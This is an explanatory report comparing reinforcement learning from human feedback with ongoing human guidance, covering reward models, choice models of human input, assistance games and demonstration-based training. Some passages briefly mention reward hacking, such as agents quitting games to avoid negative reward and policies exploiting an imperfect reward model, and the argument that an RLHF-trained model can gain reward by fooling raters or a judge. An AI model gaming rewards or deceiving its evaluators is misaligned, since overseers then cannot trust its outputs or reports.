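# Ongoing human guidance during training, compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

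## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and what ongoing guidance changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its outputs. People compare outputs, a neural network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the network scores highly. ChatGPT made the method famous, though researchers had already used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ongoing human guidance is a looser term that overlaps a good deal with RLHF. It means that people respond to what a system does while it is still learning, for example, by taking the controls from a robot, pressing a button when it goes wrong, telling a chatbot what it should have written, or revising the rules a system trains under.

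### A thermostat that learns

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The state is the room's temperature, and the two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. After each action, the thermostat receives a reward, a number that is higher when the room is close to 70. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, training shifts the policy towards the actions that led to more reward, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. The training loop consists of observing the state, choosing an action, receiving a reward and updating the policy. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory or rollout.

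In a large system, the policy is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). Training changes these numbers in small steps, either to lower a loss, which measures error, or to raise the expected reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in the same terms, with the text so far as the state and the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, as the action. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token of a huge body of text, so it begins with a policy of sorts. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower aim, and post-training covers everything that follows pretraining.

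The thermostat is an easy case because anyone can write down its reward. Nobody has a comparable formula for a helpful answer, or for a household robot that puts things away where its owners like them. Hand-written substitutes tend to have loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. RLHF replaces the hand-written reward with one that a network learns from human feedback.

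### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most accounts of RLHF still follow its method.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with demonstrations. To train GPT-3 this way, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and researchers fine-tuned the model on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step is supervised learning. At each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the person wrote, so the loss falls as the model learns to imitate the demonstration. Roboticists use the same method on recorded movements and call it behaviour cloning.

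The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of four answers contains 6 of them and a ranking of nine contains 36.

The comparisons train the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

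$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r_\theta(x, y_2) - r_\theta(x, y_1)\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". The left side is the probability that a person shown both answers picks $y_1$. On the right, $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer, $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point for $y_1$ gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula never predicts a choice with certainty, so it allows for people who disagree or make mistakes. Its predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every score changes none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore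 had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

Last comes reinforcement learning. The model from the supervised step receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

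$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r_\theta(x, y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and answers $y$ that the current policy $\pi_\phi$ generates. The policy has parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the reward model stay fixed from here on, so only $\phi$ changes.

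The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the new policy is four times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer. The natural logarithm of four is about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.1$ that answer loses about 0.14 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the new policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model, even when moving away would earn more reward. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that moves far enough from the starting model can find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, which restored most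 of the performance the model had lost on standard language tests.

For language models, this last step is a fairly limited form of reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that the model usually receives one score for the whole answer, and that the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. By contrast, when a thermostat turns on the heat, it changes the temperature it has to respond to next.

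No one looks at the answers during this step either. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for it, none of which had human labels. The policy trains on its own current outputs (on-policy data), but the scores are based on older human judgements. For InstructGPT, most of those judgements were about answers from the supervised models.

### Three questions about human input

The people in the thermostat's house might not be able to say what temperature they want, only whether they are comfortable. They could compare two evenings and pick the better one, and a reward model could learn from many such choices. They could also turn the heater off, press a "too warm" button, explain that the bedroom should be cooler at night, or forbid heating while a window is open. All of this is human feedback in the everyday sense. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz,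 Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and needed nine dimensions to classify what they found. They consider the pairwise comparison a very limited form of feedback. Three questions are enough to tell the main methods apart: what the person supplies, when they supply it, and whether it changes the policy directly or first trains a reward that the policy learns to maximise.

| Method | What the person supplies | When | How it reaches the policy |
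|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in RLHF | A choice between outputs, or a ranking of them | In batches, between rounds of training | Through a learned reward |
| Demonstrations | Complete examples of the desired behaviour | Usually before the learner acts at all | Directly: the policy copies the actions |
| Interventions | The right actions, at the moment they are needed | While the learner acts, once a person sees it failing | Usually directly, as new training examples; some methods build a reward from the fact that the person stepped in |
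| Live approval | A signal of good or bad | While the learner acts, or just after | Either way: it can adjust the policy or train a model of the person's judgement |
| Verbal corrections | A statement of what should have been different | During a task, or after an answer | Often directly; a reward model can also learn from them |
| Symbolic rules | Explicit conditions and consequences in a formal language | Before training, with later revisions | Directly, when a program blocks actions; otherwise through a reward that people write by hand |
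| Written principles | A document in ordinary language | Before training, with later revisions | Either way: through examples that follow the document, or through a reward from a model that applies it |

Ongoing human guidance is input that people give in response to what the learner does as it trains, or that they revise as its faults appear. The column on timing therefore matters most. A fixed set of demonstrations or rules becomes ongoing guidance only once people add to it because of something the learner did.

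The plainest examples come from robot training. In *RoboCopilot* (2025), a robot arm starts with a policy trained on demonstrations. A person watches it work and takes over by remote control when it fails, and the system keeps fine-tuning the policy on the person's actions so that takeovers become rarer. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), the teacher also has a button, and every attempt counts as good until the teacher presses it. The teacher does so when the movement has gone wrong in a way that is hard to correct, and steers the arm when the fix is easy. Both systems train the policy directly on the person's input, without a reward model. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) generalises this approach by treating demonstrations, steering and spoken comments as noisy evidence of one policy that the person has in mind. It updates the robot's policy using a separate loss function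 for each kind of input.

### A difference of degree

People can do more in RLHF than judge answers once. It begins with demonstrations, the most direct input in the table, and its later steps can repeat. Ouyang and colleagues note that comparisons and reinforcement learning "can be iterated continuously", with fresh comparisons of the newest policy's answers. The general algorithm in Kaufmann and colleagues is also a loop, in which a person answers new questions on every pass before the policy trains again. If the loop runs often enough, RLHF meets the definition of ongoing guidance. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, count RLHF as a human-in-the-loop method, along with advice on actions, demonstrations and forbidden actions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of InstructGPT in January 2022, used the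 same phrase.

Kaufmann and colleagues draw the line at attendance. In RLHF as they define it the person takes part interactively but need not be present all the time, and the learner never has to wait for an answer. That seems the most useful way to put the difference, since it concerns the working arrangement and leaves the algorithm open. (They also stretch the term RLHF to cover corrections, advice and natural language, provided these train a reward model. Most writers on language models mean comparisons.)

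Ongoing guidance and RLHF overlap in their algorithms. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) covers some interactive methods that fit a model of the teacher's approval and then train on it, which is the central step in RLHF, but with a teacher present during training. Training on written principles often uses reinforcement learning as well. Conversely, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons as RLHF but drops the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model.

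Both approaches also rely on demonstrations, because an untrained robot moves at random and its teacher would have to intervene nearly all the time. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* observes that this would hardly differ from recording demonstrations in the first place.

### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models now use RLHF as one stage among several. In his November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program, rather than a person, determines a verifiable reward by checking the output, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known result. The typical sequence in *WildTrace* (2026) is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning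 versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds a shift towards mixed pipelines in application papers from 2023 to 2025.

The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish their full training methods, so the details here come from open models. Tülu 3, released in 2024, was trained on about a million instruction examples, most of them machine-written, then on about a million preference pairs on the model's own outputs, and then in a small run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was the central part of training for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. Reward models for general preferences were used only in the final stage, alongside more problems with checkable answers.

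In 2026 several developers moved to training specialist models and merging them. They fine-tune one shared model, then train separate copies of it on different domains with heavy reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answers, and the specialists supply the targets it trains on. This is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model with a technical report on the modern version. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten each. Practice still varies, and GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before its distillation.

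These stages use a great deal of computing. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, although the later quarters are projections. The amount of human judgement used in training has not grown in proportion. Where a task has no checkable answer, current training relies heavily on other language models as graders, and a person's opinion then affects the policy only through the instructions or examples that shaped the grader.

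## What each kind of human input tells the learner

When someone presses a robot's off switch, the robot was evidently doing something wrong, but the press alone doesn't show what the person wanted instead. To learn from it, the learner needs some account of how people's wishes lead to their actions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a single account that covers nearly every kind of input by treating each one as a choice. The person picked, from several options, one that does well, or fairly well, on a reward function that only the person knows. The learner works backwards from the choice to the reward functions that would make it likely.

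### Human input as a choice

The method needs a set of options, $\mathcal{C}$, containing everything the person could have done. It also needs a grounding function, $\psi$, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function scores behaviour and can't score a sentence or a button press. The probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

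The numerator grows with the reward of the behaviour that $c$ stands for. The denominator adds up the same quantity over all the options, so the probabilities sum to one. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good options, and is different from the $\beta$ that weights the KL penalty in RLHF. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always chooses the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

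Psychologists and economists have long used this formula to model human choice. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from the idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose someone's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the formula gives the one with the most entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

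The kinds of input differ in their options and in what the options stand for:

| Input | What the person could have done | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of the two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Show any possible behaviour | The behaviour itself |
| Correction | Push the robot to any other position at that moment | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
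| Switching off | Press the switch, or leave the robot alone | Standing still for the rest of the task, or carrying on as planned |
| Language | Give any instruction that makes sense for the task | Every behaviour that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

A comparison is the only kind of input that shows the person all the options. For every other kind, the designer has to guess what else the person might have done, and that guess affects what the learner concludes. For example, a robot that never moves fully complies with the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. The formula takes into account the instructions the person could have given instead, so it lowers the probability that the person wanted the robot to stay still.

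Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two routes to the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the learner can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal because both routes reach it. A full demonstration also shows that the goal matters, because the person could have shown a route that ended somewhere else. A push that moves the robot off the rug gives much the same information as the demonstration, except about the goal, since every path the person could have produced by pushing ends at the goal.

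The same treatment applies to evidence people give unintentionally. If a spotless carpet lies between a robot and the far side of a room, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should too.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot can behave in three ways, A, B and C, and the learner has two candidate reward functions. Under $r_A$, A, B and C earn 2, 1 and 0. Under $r_C$, they earn 0, 1 and 2. The learner starts with equal probability on each reward function, and $\beta$ is 1.

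A person compares A with B and picks B. If $r_A$ is correct, the probability of that choice is $e^1/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.27. If $r_C$ is correct, the probability is $e^1/(e^0+e^1)$, or about 0.73. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward function's starting probability by the probability of the choice under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one, so the probability of $r_C$ rises from 0.5 to about 0.73.

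Suppose the person demonstrates C instead, with all three behaviours available. This demonstration has a probability of about 0.09 under $r_A$ and 0.67 under $r_C$, so the probability of $r_C$ rises to about 0.88.

A correction can carry as little information as a comparison. If the robot is doing A, and the person can only leave it alone or nudge it into B, a nudge brings the probability of $r_C$ to 0.73, as the comparison did. Switching the robot off has the same effect if standing still would earn a reward of 1 under both reward functions.

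How much the learner gains from an input depends on how differently the candidate reward functions rate the options, not on whether the input is a demonstration or a comparison. A comparison in which C beats A also gives 0.88, and a demonstration of B gives no information because B has the same probability under both reward functions. The practical advantage of a demonstration is that the person can produce C even if nobody thought to offer it.

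The learner combines inputs by multiplying their effects on the odds. Each choice of B over A multiplies the odds in favour of $r_C$ by about 2.7, so two such choices shift the odds as much as one demonstration of C. This assumes that the inputs are independent of each other once the reward function is fixed. If a person misunderstands the task and makes the same mistake ten times, the learner therefore treats the mistakes as ten independent pieces of evidence.

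The formula can also help decide what to ask for next, by estimating which kind of input is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty most. When Jeon and colleagues tried a version of this in simulated grid worlds, demonstrations worked best early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. RLHF for language models uses the same order, but its demonstrations train the policy rather than a reward.

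### Six kinds of simulated feedback

The formula covers what a perfectly informed learner should conclude from an input, but neural networks trained on thousands of inputs may do something else. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback across ten environments: six simulated bodies that run, walk or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. They generated the feedback using each environment's true reward function and a set of expert policies trained on it.

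The experiments began with 10,000 segments of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long, from policies at various stages of training. A rating was a score from 1 to 10 based on a segment's true reward, and a comparison was a choice of the better of two segments. For demonstrations, an expert policy acted from the same starting points, and the reward model learned to score the expert's behaviour above random behaviour. A correction paired the expert's behaviour with the original segment. A description was a single score for a group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference was a comparison of two such groups. A separate reward model was trained on each kind of feedback, and a new policy was then trained using each reward model.

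No kind of feedback was best in every environment. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, but demonstrations worked better for the swimming body. In three environments, some kinds of feedback matched the expert policies. In others, such as one with a four-legged body called Ant, every kind did much worse than training on the true reward. Comparisons did relatively well when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback.

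Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, measured by their correlation with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions lost less. But a moderate amount of error sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors mostly reversed close calls, which made the reward model rely more on larger differences.

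That oddity fits a wider finding that a reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor guide to the performance of the policy trained on it. In Ant, policies performed poorly even though their reward models agreed closely with the true reward, while a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward models that agreed much less. This is probably because the researchers measured agreement on stored segments, and a policy in training reaches situations that those segments don't cover. Checking how well a reward model predicts held-out judgements may therefore be an unreliable way to choose between kinds of feedback.

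Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. The researchers averaged the six reward models' scores, and also tried weighting the least uncertain scores more heavily. For HalfCheetah, a running body, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes did worse. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, combinations without corrections did better than those with them.

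All of this feedback was simulated, which matters most for descriptions, the kind that appeared to perform best. These were numerical averages of the true reward over thousands of groups of situations, and it is hard to imagine a person supplying anything so precise. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect. Their experiment is good evidence that networks can learn from many kinds of input, but it can't show which kind people should give.

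An earlier experiment did include people. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained one reward model on all three kinds of input. To deal with the problem of unknown options, their program creates some by slightly altering the path that the person showed, and the reward model learns to score the person's path above the altered ones.

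In simulation, all three kinds of input together worked better than any one or two of them. Corrections alone also worked better than demonstrations alone, which Mehta and Losey attribute to timing. The simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot updated its reward model, whereas each correction responded to what the robot had just learned. If they are right, part of the apparent benefit of corrections comes from guiding the robot as it learns.

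Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to the table, using four learning methods. Each method learned from six inputs. The combined method received two of each kind and came closer to the intended movement than two of the other methods on every task, but it clearly beat the third, a version of behaviour cloning, on only one. The methods differed in their algorithms as well as their inputs, so the mixture of inputs can't explain all of the improvement.

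### Assistance games

In all the approaches so far, the person teaches and the learner draws conclusions. In an assistance game, the person and the system act together as two players who share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system has to work out the goal from what the person does while it is already trying to help.

Formally, $\theta$ stands for the goal. At each step $t$ the person takes an action $a^H_t$ and the assistant takes an action $a^R_t$ in a shared state $s_t$. Both then receive the same reward $R_t$, which depends on the state, the two actions and the goal. The person's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on what has happened so far. Together they try to maximise

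$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. They argue that under RLHF, a model can gain reward by fooling the raters, and scoring one answer at a time gives it little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's real goal, so the model gains nothing by misleading the user, and asking a question that clarifies the goal can increase its reward later.

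The idea dates from the mid-2010s, but researchers had tried it only on problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in the block-building game Minecraft. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and builds it in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The assistant moves around the same space, placing and breaking blocks, but can't see the blueprint. Each correct block action earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

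The best of several variants of PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, built only about 7% of the house. Early in training, an assistant that knows nothing about the house mostly puts blocks in the wrong places, so the clearest lesson it can draw from the rewards is to do nothing.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules of those games, including what counts as a win. The assistant is given neither the blueprint nor the person's next move, so its network learns to predict each block of the blueprint and each action the person will take, and the search uses these predictions. With the same simulated partner, AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house and cut the partner's block actions from 200 to 158.

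The trial had 16 participants. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. If AssistanceZero had built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

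The comparison with RLHF is weaker than the paper's framing suggests. The rival assistant went through stages like pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that they left this stage out because raters would struggle to judge single actions, more than half of which are just movements. The rival assistant's examples of good assistance also came from half of only 18 recorded sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise at length in simulation, where it was scored using the true goal. The study shows that an assistance game can produce a useful helper in a fairly complex setting, but whether it would beat a full RLHF system is still unknown.

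Corrections also work differently here than in most of the methods in this report. Breaking a block changes the assistant's estimate of this house but doesn't retrain the network. Training ended before any participant used the assistant, and the human input during training came from a model of a person, fitted to the recorded sessions.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, though it might still gain by fooling the judge. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that AssistanceZero works well in practice, but that neither it nor an earlier algorithm comes with a proof that it learns to play optimally. Finding the best pair of policies is computationally intractable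 in general, even when both players want the same thing.

### When people do not choose as the formula predicts

AssistanceZero needed a simulated person to train with, and the search for a good one also tested the choice formula. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of a person. Two were trained only to earn reward, one of them with some randomness added to approximate the formula. The other six imitated recordings of five real builders, and some of these models also used planning.

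The two reward-driven builders predicted people's next actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The one based on the formula finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The assistants that trained with these two builders performed worst when paired with the other simulated people. The best assistants had trained with builders that combined imitation and planning. Those builders worked at about a human pace and made more humanlike choices.

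Much of the trouble comes from using one number, $\beta$, to represent everything that makes people imperfect. The taxonomy of feedback by Metz and colleagues separates factors related to the person, the interface and the learning model, and adds seven measures of feedback quality. It treats each piece of feedback as dependent on the circumstances in which it was given, including what the person knows, how tired they are and what the screen is showing them. The formula accounts for all this only through $\beta$ and the set of options, and a designer can get both wrong.

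In the worked example, suppose the person chooses almost at random, with a true $\beta$ of 0.1. If they choose B over A, the probability of $r_C$ should rise only to about 0.52. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 would instead raise it to 0.73, and one that assumes 5 would raise it to 0.99.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied such errors in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, mainly in simulated grid worlds, and found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. They also give a proof that explains why. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes, so a low value only makes the learner more cautious. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of their choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially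 as the assumed $\beta$ rises. When $\beta$ is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume that people are less reliable than they seem.

That advice is incomplete when the learner also decides what to ask. Demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it, so the learner may need a low $\beta$ for a person's demonstrations and a high one for the same person's comparisons. A learner that uses one value for both may keep requesting clumsy demonstrations instead of reliable comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative when people are noisy, even if $\beta$ is the same for both, because there are many more ways to make a mistake in a demonstration. The usual order of demonstrations first and comparisons later is therefore not always best.

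They propose measuring $\beta$ by giving people a known goal and watching how well they pursue it. In simulation this helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism, where no value of $\beta$ fitted the behaviour well. A trial with seven people also favoured measured values over the default of 1. Measuring $\beta$ this way requires assigning the person a goal, which is easier in a grid world than with questions of taste or ethics.

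The learner can make worse mistakes when it is wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

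The same error can occur in the worked example. Suppose that $r_A$ is correct, so the person wants A, but they can only manage B or C. They sensibly choose B. If the learner treats the choice as between B and C, it lowers the probability of $r_C$ to 0.27. If it wrongly treats the choice as between A and B, it raises that probability to 0.73, moving towards the opposite of what the person wants.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and those the learner assumed. The worst results came when the learner wrongly thought the best option was available and also overlooked some that really were. The average loss of reward was then about nine times as large as when the learner assumed extra options but overlooked none. Some other mismatches did no harm on average. The researchers tentatively suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

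One of their own tests shows the limits of that advice. They simulated a person who takes "goal" to mean where a route must end, and so never considers stopping anywhere else. The only way to the goal led through lava. The robot's set of options contained all the person's options plus one route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. This one extra option gave the robot a badly wrong idea of what the person wanted.

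## Training on demonstrations

A learner can treat a demonstration as evidence of what the person wants, as in the choice formula, but it is much more common for the learner to simply copy what the person did.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning starts with a dataset $D$ of demonstrations, each a sequence of situations $s_t$ and the actions $a_t$ that the demonstrator took in them. Training minimises

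$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. An action with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, one with 50% adds about 0.7, and one with 1% adds about 4.6. The largest penalties therefore fall on demonstrated actions that the policy would hardly ever take.

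For a language model, $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far, and $a_t$ is the next token. For a robot arm, $s_t$ might be a camera image and the positions of the joints, and $a_t$ the next movement, which a person usually supplies by remote control. Movements are continuous, so a simple policy outputs a single guess, and training minimises the squared distance between that guess and the person's movement. But if half the demonstrations pass a chair on the left and half on the right, the guess with the smallest squared error goes straight into the chair. Newer robot policies avoid this problem because they can represent several distinct movements.

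*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists further weaknesses. The loss doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so it may penalize inventing a fact no more than choosing a different synonym. It also rewards imitating bad demonstrations as much as imitating good ones. And the policy trains only on situations the demonstrator reached, so small mistakes can take it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more mistakes.

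### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise it. The classical argument for this extra step is that a reward can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze. A policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell, whereas the reward only has to favour reaching the goal without passing through walls. A learner with the right reward can work out the turns itself, including in parts of the maze not covered by any demonstration.

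Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is always zero is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every action equally good. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) point out that successful versions all add strong assumptions. Maximum-entropy methods assume that people choose according to the formula in the previous section. Adversarial methods train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and reward the learner when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. Shenfeld and colleagues count RLHF, which relies on comparisons, as a third version. Traditional inverse reinforcement learning also scales poorly, which helps explain why most developers copy demonstrations and collect comparisons separately.

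### What RLHF added in 2020 and 2022

Two OpenAI studies gave evidence that comparisons could improve on demonstrations. In the first, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The demonstrations were the posters' own summaries, taken from a filtered set of about 123,000 posts. Hired raters then made almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons.

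Raters compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, 43% of the time. Perfect imitation of the posters would score 50%, so the larger model was close to the limit of imitation, and the RLHF model had exceeded it. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters scored about 70%, or about 65% after adjusting for the greater length of its summaries. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a demonstration-trained model of the same size.

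The raters were fairly dependable by the study's own standard, since they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The demonstrations were the weak point, because they were whatever summaries Reddit users had happened to write. Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, but nobody spent a similar amount of time writing excellent ones for the other model to copy. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required this, and say it was too expensive.

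InstructGPT was a better test in one respect, because contractors wrote its demonstrations specifically for training it. Ouyang and colleagues found that plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, then GPT-3 fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and that the RLHF model did best. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the RLHF model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to the demonstration-trained model's about 73% of the time.

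Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred these models' answers less than 30% of the time when comparing them with answers from the model trained on demonstrations, which had learned from far fewer examples. Examples that matched what customers asked for were evidently far more useful than a large number of loosely related ones.

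RLHF's further gain came with additional human input, the contractors' rankings. It also used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for training on demonstrations and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion calculations per second.) The same contractors supplied the training data and judged the results, but a separate group who had supplied none of the data had similar preferences. The two studies show that comparisons are useful after training on demonstrations, but they don't show which kind of input is the better use of a person's time.

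### Learning from a handful of examples

Demonstrations can also be more useful when they are compared with the model's own attempts. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), uses fewer than ten examples of a user's writing. It first fine-tunes the model briefly on the examples. The model then writes several answers to the same prompts, and DITTO treats the user's own text as preferred to every one of them. It trains the model on these assumed preferences with DPO, then repeats the cycle with new answers from the updated model. With seven examples and ten answers to each prompt, one round produces 70 comparisons without human labeling.

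About 70% of the comparisons in each training batch pair the user's text with the latest model's answers. Another 20% pair it with answers from earlier versions, and the remaining 10% pair answers from two versions of the model, with the later version's answer treated as better.

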